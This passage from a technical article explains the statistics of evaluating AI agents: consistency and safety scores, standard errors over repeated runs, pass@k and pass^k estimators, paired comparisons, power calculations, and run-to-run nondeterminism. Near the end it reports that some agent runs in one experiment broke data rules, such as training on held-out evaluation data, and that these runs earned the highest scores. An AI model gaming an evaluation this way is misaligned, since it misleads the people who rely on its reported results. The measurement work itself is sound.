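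The way the overall score is built probably explains some of its slow rise. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for improvement. An agent also gets a lower consistency score if it reaches the same result by different routes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more routes available, which would explain why smaller models often matched or beat them on consistency. The finding is stronger for outcome consistency, which ignores the route, but it is still based on two benchmarks with one scaffold each.

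### Why a consistency score needs its number of runs

Two agents can both succeed in 70% of runs and differ greatly in consistency. One always solves the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest. Its p̂ is 1 or 0 on every task, so (2p̂ − 1)² is 1 on every task and its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task, so its true consistency is (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. The first agent is much easier to manage because its owner can give a person the tasks it fails. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the consistency score should always be reported with the success rate.

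A small number of runs makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. For a task with a true success rate p and K independent runs, the expected value of the estimate is

(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

For the erratic agent, five runs give 0.16 + 0.84/5, or about 0.33, twice the true value. Twenty runs give about 0.20, and a single run gives 1 for any agent. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent correctly and publish quite different scores because they used different numbers of runs.

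Rabanser and colleagues used five runs throughout, so the bias doesn't favor any one model by design, but their scores are not comparable with scores from ten runs. The formula is equivalent to 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), and multiplying the second term by K/(K − 1) removes the bias on average. The conference version of the paper is the better source for the consistency results, because an earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation.

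### Keeping safety out of the total

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because serious violations are rare, and an average hides rare events. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. By their formula, with the highest severity set at 1, this agent's safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted part of the total, the catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025, which a slightly better confidence estimate could offset.

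This is a good reason to keep safety separate, but the safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, on 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as the catastrophic agent, though few owners would consider the two equally safe. The two measures behind the score distinguish them. The catastrophic agent has 0.99 for compliance and 0 for harm, while the other has 0.96 and 0.75. A report should therefore give both measures, and preferably a count of the most severe violations.

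Rabanser and colleagues say they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Enforcing that constraint requires enough runs to detect the harm. With five runs of each of 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs in total, and an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe in each run, there would be about a 27% chance of seeing none. The severity ratings also come from a model judge, GPT-4o, so they need the same checks as the audits' verdicts.

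### The case for a single total

A shop that needs one agent has to rank the candidates, and a profile doesn't rank them when each leads on at least one measure. The shop will then weigh the measures informally, perhaps without noticing. A published total at least makes the weights visible, so others can object to them.

A long profile also makes selective quotation easy, since a developer can advertise whichever measure its agent leads on. If two equally good agents are compared on twelve independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance of at least one such difference is 46%. The list of measures also has no natural end. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add recoverability and governability to Rabanser and colleagues' four dimensions and count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure.

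Developers can prevent selective quotation by fixing the list of measures before the test and reporting all of them. Zhu did something similar, fixing four hypotheses before the analysis and reporting the two that failed. The weights in a total also need to be fixed in advance and reported, because a developer can choose favorable weights as easily as favorable measures. Menzo and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are not the only reasonable ones.

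### Do the measures rise and fall together?

The strongest evidence for reporting a single total is that many benchmark scores are closely correlated. If models that do well on one test do well on all of them, an average loses little information. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. They concluded that language models' abilities are "not monolithic", though the sample was small and their statistical model fitted the data rather poorly.

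Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the figure at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks. That paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although this may be based on as few as five models.

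Zhu's study is the most useful for agents because its 12 benchmarks include Terminal-Bench and two from the τ-bench family. Among 96 model configurations with complete scores, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component explained 79% of the variation. Zhu then predicted each of four work-related benchmarks from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. This small advantage disappeared with decision-tree methods, which fitted the data less well. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of what distinguishes the models but still recommends reporting the benchmarks separately.

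These correlations partly reflect progress over time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu adjusted for release date, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall. Buyers usually compare models released around the same time, so a total may be less informative for them than the correlations suggest.

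More importantly, these studies correlate measures of capability only with one another, so they don't show that success goes together with rule-keeping, low cost or consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that. The evidence therefore reasonably supports averaging several capability benchmarks, but offers very little support for combining success and rule-keeping scores into one total.

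### Ability profiles

Even an average of a model's capabilities can be a poor guide to its performance on a particular task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each test question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of natural science. They define a model's ability on a scale as the difficulty level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

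In their simplest example, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the task demands 4 on the second ability, where the model has only 2. The averages would suggest success, since the model's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. The model's high level on the third ability doesn't help because the task demands only 1 there.

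Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models and 16,108 questions. Some models were stronger than others on some abilities and weaker on others. Larger models tended to know more, while models trained to reason step by step were better at logic, identifying relevant information and social understanding. A predictor that used only each question's ratings estimated the chance that a model would answer it correctly. Given one question that the model solved and one that it failed, the predictor gave the solved question the higher chance about 84% of the time, on average across the models. A single benchmark score can't separate the two questions, because it assigns every question the same chance.

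This study tested models up to OpenAI's o1, which is now old, and few of its questions involved acting over many steps. The results show that ability profiles can predict success on single questions, but they don't yet show that the profiles work as well for long agent tasks.

### Choosing an agent from a profile

A buyer can still rank agents from a profile. They can set minimum standards, such as no unauthorized refunds in testing, and then rank the agents that meet them by success or cost. They can also weight the measures using their own costs.

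Leaving speed aside, the shop's choice between agents A and B depends on what failed runs and broken rules cost it. If a failed run costs $4 in staff time and a broken rule costs $2, A costs an average of 0.20 × $4 + 0.40 × $2 = $1.60 per request and B costs $1.40, so the shop should choose B. In another shop, where a failed run also costs $4 but a broken rule costs only $1, A costs $1.20 and B costs $1.30, so it should choose A.

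## The statistics of repeated runs

The shop's choice between agents A and B depended on a difference of 10 or 20 cents per request, and the calculation treated every rate as exact. In practice, the shop would have to estimate those rates from a limited number of runs and tasks. If the shop retested an agent on the same tasks, its score would change a little because a language model's output varies between runs. On other tasks of the same kind, the score could change more because some tasks are harder than others.

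### Two margins of error

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. An agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on 40 of them, 0.5 on another 40 and 0.2 on the last 20. Its true success rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The evaluator doesn't know these probabilities and can only run the agent and count its successes.

A single run scores 1 or 0. If the chance of success is p, the variance of that score is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for a task that the agent always solves or always fails. Averaging K independent runs divides the variance by K, and averaging over N tasks then divides it by N. In the example, the mean of p(1 − p) over the 100 tasks is 0.168. With one run per task, the benchmark score has a standard deviation of √(0.168/100) = 0.041, or 4.1 points. Five runs per task reduce it to 1.8 points, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

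This is the right error for someone who cares only about these 100 tasks. A shop owner is more likely to treat them as a sample from a large pool of similar requests and to want the success rate on the whole pool. Another sample might contain 50 easy tasks instead of 40. The chances themselves have a variance of 0.072 between tasks (the mean of p² is 0.432, and 0.432 − 0.60² = 0.072), which adds a second term to the error:

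standard error = √( V/N + W/(NK) )

Here V is the variance of p between tasks and W is the mean of p(1 − p). The standard error is the standard deviation the score would have over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, and about 95% of the repeated scores would fall within two standard errors of the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for tests of language models, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it for agents. The table gives the standard errors for the example in percentage points.

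| Runs per task | Error for the same 100 tasks | Error for other tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.7 |

Only adding tasks can bring the last column below 2.7 points, because V/N does not depend on K, the number of runs per task. With 500 runs in total, an evaluator would get an error of 2.2 points from 500 tasks run once each, compared with 3.2 points from 100 tasks run five times each. But someone has to write the extra tasks, and single runs can't show how consistent the agent is on any one task.

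Both columns require independent runs. If a provider's servers are faulty all afternoon, every run that afternoon does worse, and averaging those runs doesn't remove the effect. The last column also requires the tasks to be a random sample of the pool, but few benchmarks are built that way. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, to reduce run-to-run variation, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives the answer it finds more likely, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run-to-run variation, which more runs could have averaged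 out, but triples the variance between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

### Calculating the errors from real runs

To estimate the standard error when generalizing to other tasks, the evaluator averages the runs on each task, takes the standard deviation of these averages and divides it by √N, where N is the number of tasks. Random variation between runs widens the spread of the averages, so the result already includes both between-task and between-run variation.

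The standard error for a fixed set of tasks uses only the variation between runs of each task. For N tasks with K runs each, it is (1/N) × √(Σ sᵢ²/K), where sᵢ² is the sample variance of the runs on task i. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that try to improve themselves at scientific research, uses this method. One agent scored 0.505 in its initial version and 0.509 in an evolved version, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. The standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so the gain of 0.004 could easily be due to chance. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) uses a similar calculation and notes that its intervals may not achieve their stated coverage because it has only three runs per task.

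A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent. In the example, this gives 500 runs on 100 tasks a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 points, which is correct only if each run used a different task. The correct standard error is 1.8 points for results on the same 100 tasks and 3.2 points for results that should generalize to other tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct formula for generalizing to other tasks gave 7.3.

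The shortcut instead overstates the error when the question is about the same tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a session of 512 runs of a small coding agent, four on each of 128 tasks. The shortcut gives an error of 1.75 points, while the variation within tasks gives only 1.01. Over two such sessions, the agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved ten, so luck could affect only the remaining 35.

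The intraclass correlation is the proportion of the total variance that lies between tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a measure of an agent's consistency. In the example it is 0.072/0.24, or 30%, and it would be 100% for a perfectly consistent agent. Generalizability theory extends this split of the variance to other sources.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

For a task with success chance p, pass@5 is 1 − (1 − p)⁵ and pass^5 is p⁵. Both have to be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks.

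| Success chance | Tasks | pass@5 (%) | pass^5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 100.0 | 59.0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 67.2 | 0.03 |
| Average | 100 | 92.2 | 24.9 |

Applying the formulas to the overall success rate of 60% would give 99% and 8%, which are both badly wrong.

Real evaluations have to estimate these figures from counts. Suppose an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unbiased estimates are

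pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues gave the formula for pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and Yao and colleagues gave the one for pass^k. Both formulas count groups of k runs. If an agent succeeds in five of ten runs, the ten runs form 45 pairs. Both runs succeed in 10 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 10/45, or 22%. Both fail in another 10, so at least one succeeds in the remaining 35, and pass@2 is 35/45, or 78%.

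A simpler method puts the observed success rate into the formulas, which gives 0.5² = 25% for pass^2 and 75% for pass@2. These figures are biased because the method effectively can pair a run with itself. The bias can be large when there are few runs. With five runs per task in the 100-task example, the simple method gives an average pass^5 of about 33% instead of 25%, and a pass@5 of 86% instead of 92%. This bias makes the agent look more consistent than it is and understates how much retries would help.

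Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. In the example, with five runs per task, pass^5 has a run-to-run error of 3.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the plain success rate. Ten runs per task reduce the pass^5 error to 2.1 points. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), which studies text generation rather than agents, concludes that 2k to 4k runs are enough for a stable pass@k.

The error estimate for an individual task can also be misleading. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs. The estimated error is then zero, even though the agent will sometimes fail the task.

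The unbiased formulas don't work when k is larger than the number of runs. For these cases, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates the distribution of success probabilities across tasks, then calculates the measures from it. With five runs per task and k = 60, this method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one dataset and from 13.7 to 1.4 on another. When k was no larger than the number of runs, the simpler estimates were more accurate on two of the three datasets.

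### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose a developer improves the agent's scaffold. The agent's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on the 40 tasks of medium difficulty and stays the same on the other 60, so its true success rate rises from 60% to 64%. The developer runs both versions five times on each of the 100 tasks. To judge whether the gain would hold on other tasks, they could calculate an error for each score and combine the two errors as if the scores were unrelated. The difference between the scores would then have an error of 4.5 points, which is larger than the 4-point gain.

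But the two versions faced the same tasks and mostly found the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by subtracting one version's average from the other's on each task and calculating the error from those differences. For scores A and B,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to do well on the same tasks. In the example, pairing reduces the error from 4.5 to 2.6 points. With 20 runs per task, the error is 3.9 points without pairing and 1.4 with it, so the four-point gain is nearly three times the paired error.

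Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 98 simulated retail tasks before and after extra training. Its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, and each score had an error of just over four points. If the two scores were independent, the error on the 3.9-point gain would be nearly six points, but the reported error is 0.8. Random variation between runs would alone produce an error of about that size with 20 runs per task. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a gain on these 98 tasks than of a gain on retail requests in general.

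When each agent has only one pass/fail run per task, the usual paired test is McNemar's, which ignores tasks where both agents had the same result. In the example, a single run of each version would typically leave about 19 tasks that only the new version solved and 15 that only the old one solved. If each of these 34 tasks had been equally likely to favor either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61% of the time. The developer would therefore have no good evidence of the real improvement.

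A paired comparison is valid only if both agents face the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats one planned comparison as invalid because one agent would have received the original code repository and the other a transformed copy under the same task name. In another of Jarmak's evaluations, one configuration led by 0.054 across five tasks, entirely because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three new runs per task for each configuration, the lead on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from chance. Jarmak correctly based this test on the five task averages instead of 15 separate runs.

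### Related tasks and the bootstrap

Benchmark tasks often come in groups, such as several bugs from one repository. An agent that understands the repository will tend to solve all of them, so five such tasks provide less information than five unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The formula in Miller's paper starts with the squared error for independent tasks and adds

(1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

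where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different tasks in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If tasks in a group tend to score above or below average together, the sum is positive and the error grows.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points from the simple formula. Agent benchmarks could have the same problem. If the 100 tasks in the example came from 20 repositories, five from each, and success chances for tasks in the same repository had a correlation of 0.5, the five-run error for other tasks would rise from 3.2 to 5.0 points.

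The bootstrap estimates errors without a formula. A program draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and includes every run of each task it draws. It recalculates the score and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two agents, the program draws each task with both agents' results, which keeps the pairing. If the tasks come in groups, it should draw whole groups. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses 10,000 such draws to calculate intervals for agents that edit office documents.

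Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many independent tasks, where it gives much the same answer as the formula. It is more useful for measures with awkward formulas, such as pass^k or cost per success, but it can't make up for a shortage of tasks. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) uses it because three runs per task are too few to estimate an error from the runs, but the benchmark's four tasks allow only 35 different draws, so the interval is a rough guide at best.

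### How many runs a comparison needs

A power calculation gives the number of runs needed to detect a gain of a given size. The evaluator should choose that size before the test, ideally the smallest gain that would change a decision. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives the calculation for coding agents in terms of full passes over the benchmark, with one run per task in each pass.

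Let σ be the standard deviation of the score from one pass to the next. The average of n passes has an error of σ/√n, and the difference between two agents has an error of σ√(2/n). A test with a 5% false-alarm rate reports a difference only when it is at least 1.96 of these errors from zero. For the test to detect a real gain 80% of the time (80% power), the gain Δ has to be another 0.84 errors beyond that threshold:

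Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues set σ to 1.5 points, the median they measured on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a two-point gain then takes about nine passes per agent. Halving the gain quadruples the number of passes, so detecting a one-point gain takes about 36 per agent, or 36,000 runs for the two agents together. With a single pass each, the comparison could reliably detect only gains of about six points or more.

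The formula treats σ as known. An evaluator who has to estimate it from the same passes needs slightly more passes, about ten instead of nine to detect the two-point gain. Smaller benchmarks need many more passes because their scores vary more. In the 100-task example, σ is 4.1 points, and detecting even a four-point gain takes 17 passes.

These figures apply only to gains on the same tasks. For gains on other tasks, Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes the variance of the gain itself between tasks, written ω²:

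N = 2.80² × (ω² + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B)/Δ²

In the example, the gain is ten points on 40 tasks and zero on the rest, so ω² is only 0.0024 and the developer needs 19 runs per task instead of 17. But if the gain varied between tasks with a standard deviation above 14 points, no number of runs on 100 tasks would give 80% power. In one of Miller's examples, the standard deviation is 33 points, and detecting a three-point gain takes 969 questions even with no run-to-run variation.

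### NIST AI 800-3 and mixed models

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two targets in its report NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential questions similar to them. In the example, the best estimate of both is the same success rate, but after five runs per task the error is 1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 for generalized accuracy.

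NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares three ways to calculate intervals, using results from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Calculations that use repeated runs, like those above, give narrower intervals for both. A generalized linear mixed model gives the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy.

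A mixed model estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In a basic version,

log( p/(1 − p) ) = ability of the agent + easiness of the task

The left side is the log-odds of success. The model usually treats the easiness values as random draws from a normal distribution, so analysts can use every agent's results to estimate how easy each task is, and the spread of the tasks to draw conclusions about the whole pool. Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks.

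Such a statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The tested AI models averaged about 83% on two parts of the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one with word problems about small tables and one with logical fallacies. On the table problems, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions. A developer might therefore look for table questions that the models keep getting wrong, while repeated runs would be more informative on the fallacies.

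The extra precision depends on stronger assumptions. The basic model assumes that a better agent's log-odds of success are higher by the same amount on every task. If its chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on the medium tasks, it must rise from 0.9 to 0.93 on the easy ones and from 0.2 to 0.27 on the hard ones. The new scaffold in the example improved only the medium tasks, so the basic model would be wrong for it. A more flexible model can let the gain differ between tasks, but it needs more data.

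*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, shows how much the choice of statistical analysis can matter. A paired test of whether the best human reviewer was more often correct than GPT-5.2 gave a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. A mixed model of the same data gave a p-value below 0.001. The study attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater power. But that model has only one adjustment per paper and assumes the gap between reviewers is the same on every paper, and this assumption may account for some of the apparent precision.

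### When a simple interval is enough

With one run per task, the simple formula √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ is the observed success rate, gives the correct standard error for generalizing to other tasks. In the example it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points, the same as in the first table. An evaluator can use it if there are at least a few hundred tasks, the tasks are unrelated, and the score is not close to 0% or 100%. For repeat runs on the same 100 tasks, this error is somewhat too large, but correcting it requires more than one run per task.

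A simple interval is also enough when two agents are far apart. If one solves 60 of 100 tasks and the other solves 80, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 6.3 points, less than a third of the 20-point gap. Pairing the results by task would normally reduce that error.

The simple error formula can mislead on small benchmarks. If an agent solves all 20 tasks, the formula gives an error of zero, while an exact binomial interval runs from about 83% to 100%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) cites a finding by Bowyer and colleagues that the usual intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks, and proposes Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the likely success rates. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that takes a spreadsheet of scores, with an optional column for repeated runs,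 and calculates intervals and paired comparisons designed for small samples.

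## Experiments that run the same agent many times

The power calculation for SWE-bench Verified used a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Estimating that number requires running the same agent repeatedly with nothing changed and recording how much the score varies.

### Ten passes over SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The models were Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so none of the models had been trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features and was used in DeepSWE-preview's training.

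The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored between 28.8% and 32.4% at its recommended temperature, so a developer who tested it twice could have reported a 3.6-point improvement without changing anything. The range grows with the number of passes, so the standard deviation is the better figure to compare. The table gives the average success rate in percent and the standard deviation between passes in points.

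| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

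Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread of scores in any of the six pairings. The spread looks larger in four of them, but ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and even an increase in that estimate from 0.7 to 1.2 could be chance. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

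A model can produce different outputs from the same input even at temperature 0, where it always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab. The same batch can give the same output every time, but users can't control which other requests share their batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the final digits can then change which of two candidate tokens with nearly equal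 scores ranks first.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with one prompt on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output diverged at the 58th token from the output of the prompt run alone. In batches of 32 and 128, it stayed the same. A test of one prompt can't show how common the effect is.

Batching is only one cause of differing outputs. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports different outputs even for requests sent one at a time, when the server reused stored calculations for the start of a prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied across these combinations when the model calculated with 16-bit numbers, but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers, which is good evidence that rounding causes the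 variation. Testers who use a company's hosted service normally can't choose the number format either.

An agent's tools add further variation between runs. A command may finish in time on one run and time out on the next because the machine is busy.

### How one word can change the outcome

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. In an agent, a changed word can also lead to a different command, which returns different information for the agent to use in planning its next step.

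Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token where each pair of runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the ninth at temperature 1 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Runs therefore diverged later at temperature 0, but still typically within the first 1% of the transcript.

In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a framework for building websites, steps through pages of results. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed and searched only there. It guessed correctly but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of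 the code and solved the task.

The case shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that the wording at token 94 decided the result. The runs could have gone right or wrong at many later points, and many runs that diverge early still end with the same score. Restarting the agent many times from just before and just after the split would test how much that wording mattered.

### Stable totals and unstable tasks

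An agent's total score can stay fairly steady across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The 37.4-point gap between pass@5 and pass^5 means that five attempts would give a mix of successes and failures on more than a third of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, that share was 27%. The total moves by only a point or two from run to run because lucky successes on some tasks largely cancel unlucky failures on others.

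The standard deviation of 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym is also about what independent chance on each task would produce. Fitting a beta distribution of per-task success probabilities to the three figures predicts a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. There is little sign that anything raised or lowered results across a whole pass.

Podivilov and colleagues found even more instability on their coding benchmark. The benchmark has 16 scenarios, each played once with a relaxed simulated user and once with an irritable one, for 32 test points. They ran GLM-5.1 five times, choosing a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary. It passed the automatic checks all five times on 15 points, failed all five times on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100.

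Much of this comes from how the index is built. With so many unstable points, the pass rate on the automatic checks should move by about six points between runs, but it makes up only a sixth of the index. A developer who watched only the index would think the agent was dependable, even though the same request could succeed one day and fail the next. Equal scores also don't show that the runs were alike. Jarmak traced some nearly identical repeat scores to a grader that gave different transcripts the same result.

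Pass/fail grading can hide large differences between an agent's runs on the same task. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate real business software through a browser, often for more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one human-resources task three times and earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 available points. In its best run, it finished everything except the stage in an event-ticketing program. On an expenses task, Qwen 3.6 Plus earned 80%, 70% and 10% of the points. Under strict scoring, which requires every check to pass, all six runs would score 0, so both agents would look consistent.

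Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same starting state before each run, so leftover data can't explain the differences between runs. They attribute the differences to early choices, such as which program to open first. An agent that uses 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough steps left to finish. These cases were picked to illustrate the problem, and three runs are too few to measure it. Across the four models they tested repeatedly, the best of three attempts averaged about eight points higher than a single attempt on the partial-credit score.

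### One task, 52 times

Unlike Bjarnason and colleagues, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task. The agent receives working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it may run up to 40 experiments to improve the predictions. The grader then tests the result on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5. The starting code scores 0.7148.

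The researchers paired three scaffolds with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the standard deviation of scores within a typical pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. The sampling error from using a million flights was about 0.0005, and retraining the same code changed the score by about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from the agents delivering different code. When the researchers compared two pairings that shared a model by drawing three runs of each, the weaker pairing did better in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

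Repeating one task this often shows how the results are distributed, including rare events. Every run that followed the rules improved on the starting code, the weakest by 0.0007, so a grader that only checked for an improvement would have given all of them full marks. Ten of the 312 runs broke a data rule, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and the seven highest scores all came from these runs. In the pairing with the most violations, five of 52 runs broke a rule. If that pairing had been run only three times, there would have been about a 74% chance of no violations.

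Keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score from 0.7412 to 0.7493. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076, so retries mainly protected against a bad run. A few attempts are enough to get that benefit, but ranking similar pairings takes tens of runs of each.

A real improvement can also be hard to see in single runs. Replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, but the smaller model still won 28% of comparisons between one run of each. In a preliminary round with three runs per pairing, the most expensive of the three typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

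Ten passes over 500 tasks can't provide this detail for any one task. If an agent solves a task in three of ten runs, its true chance of success could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But only the wide experiment can show what share of a benchmark's tasks luck affects. On flights from the following year, the same delivered programs' scores still varied more between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.0060) than between pairings (a gap of 0.0021), but both figures were much smaller.

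### Machine settings that repeats cannot reveal

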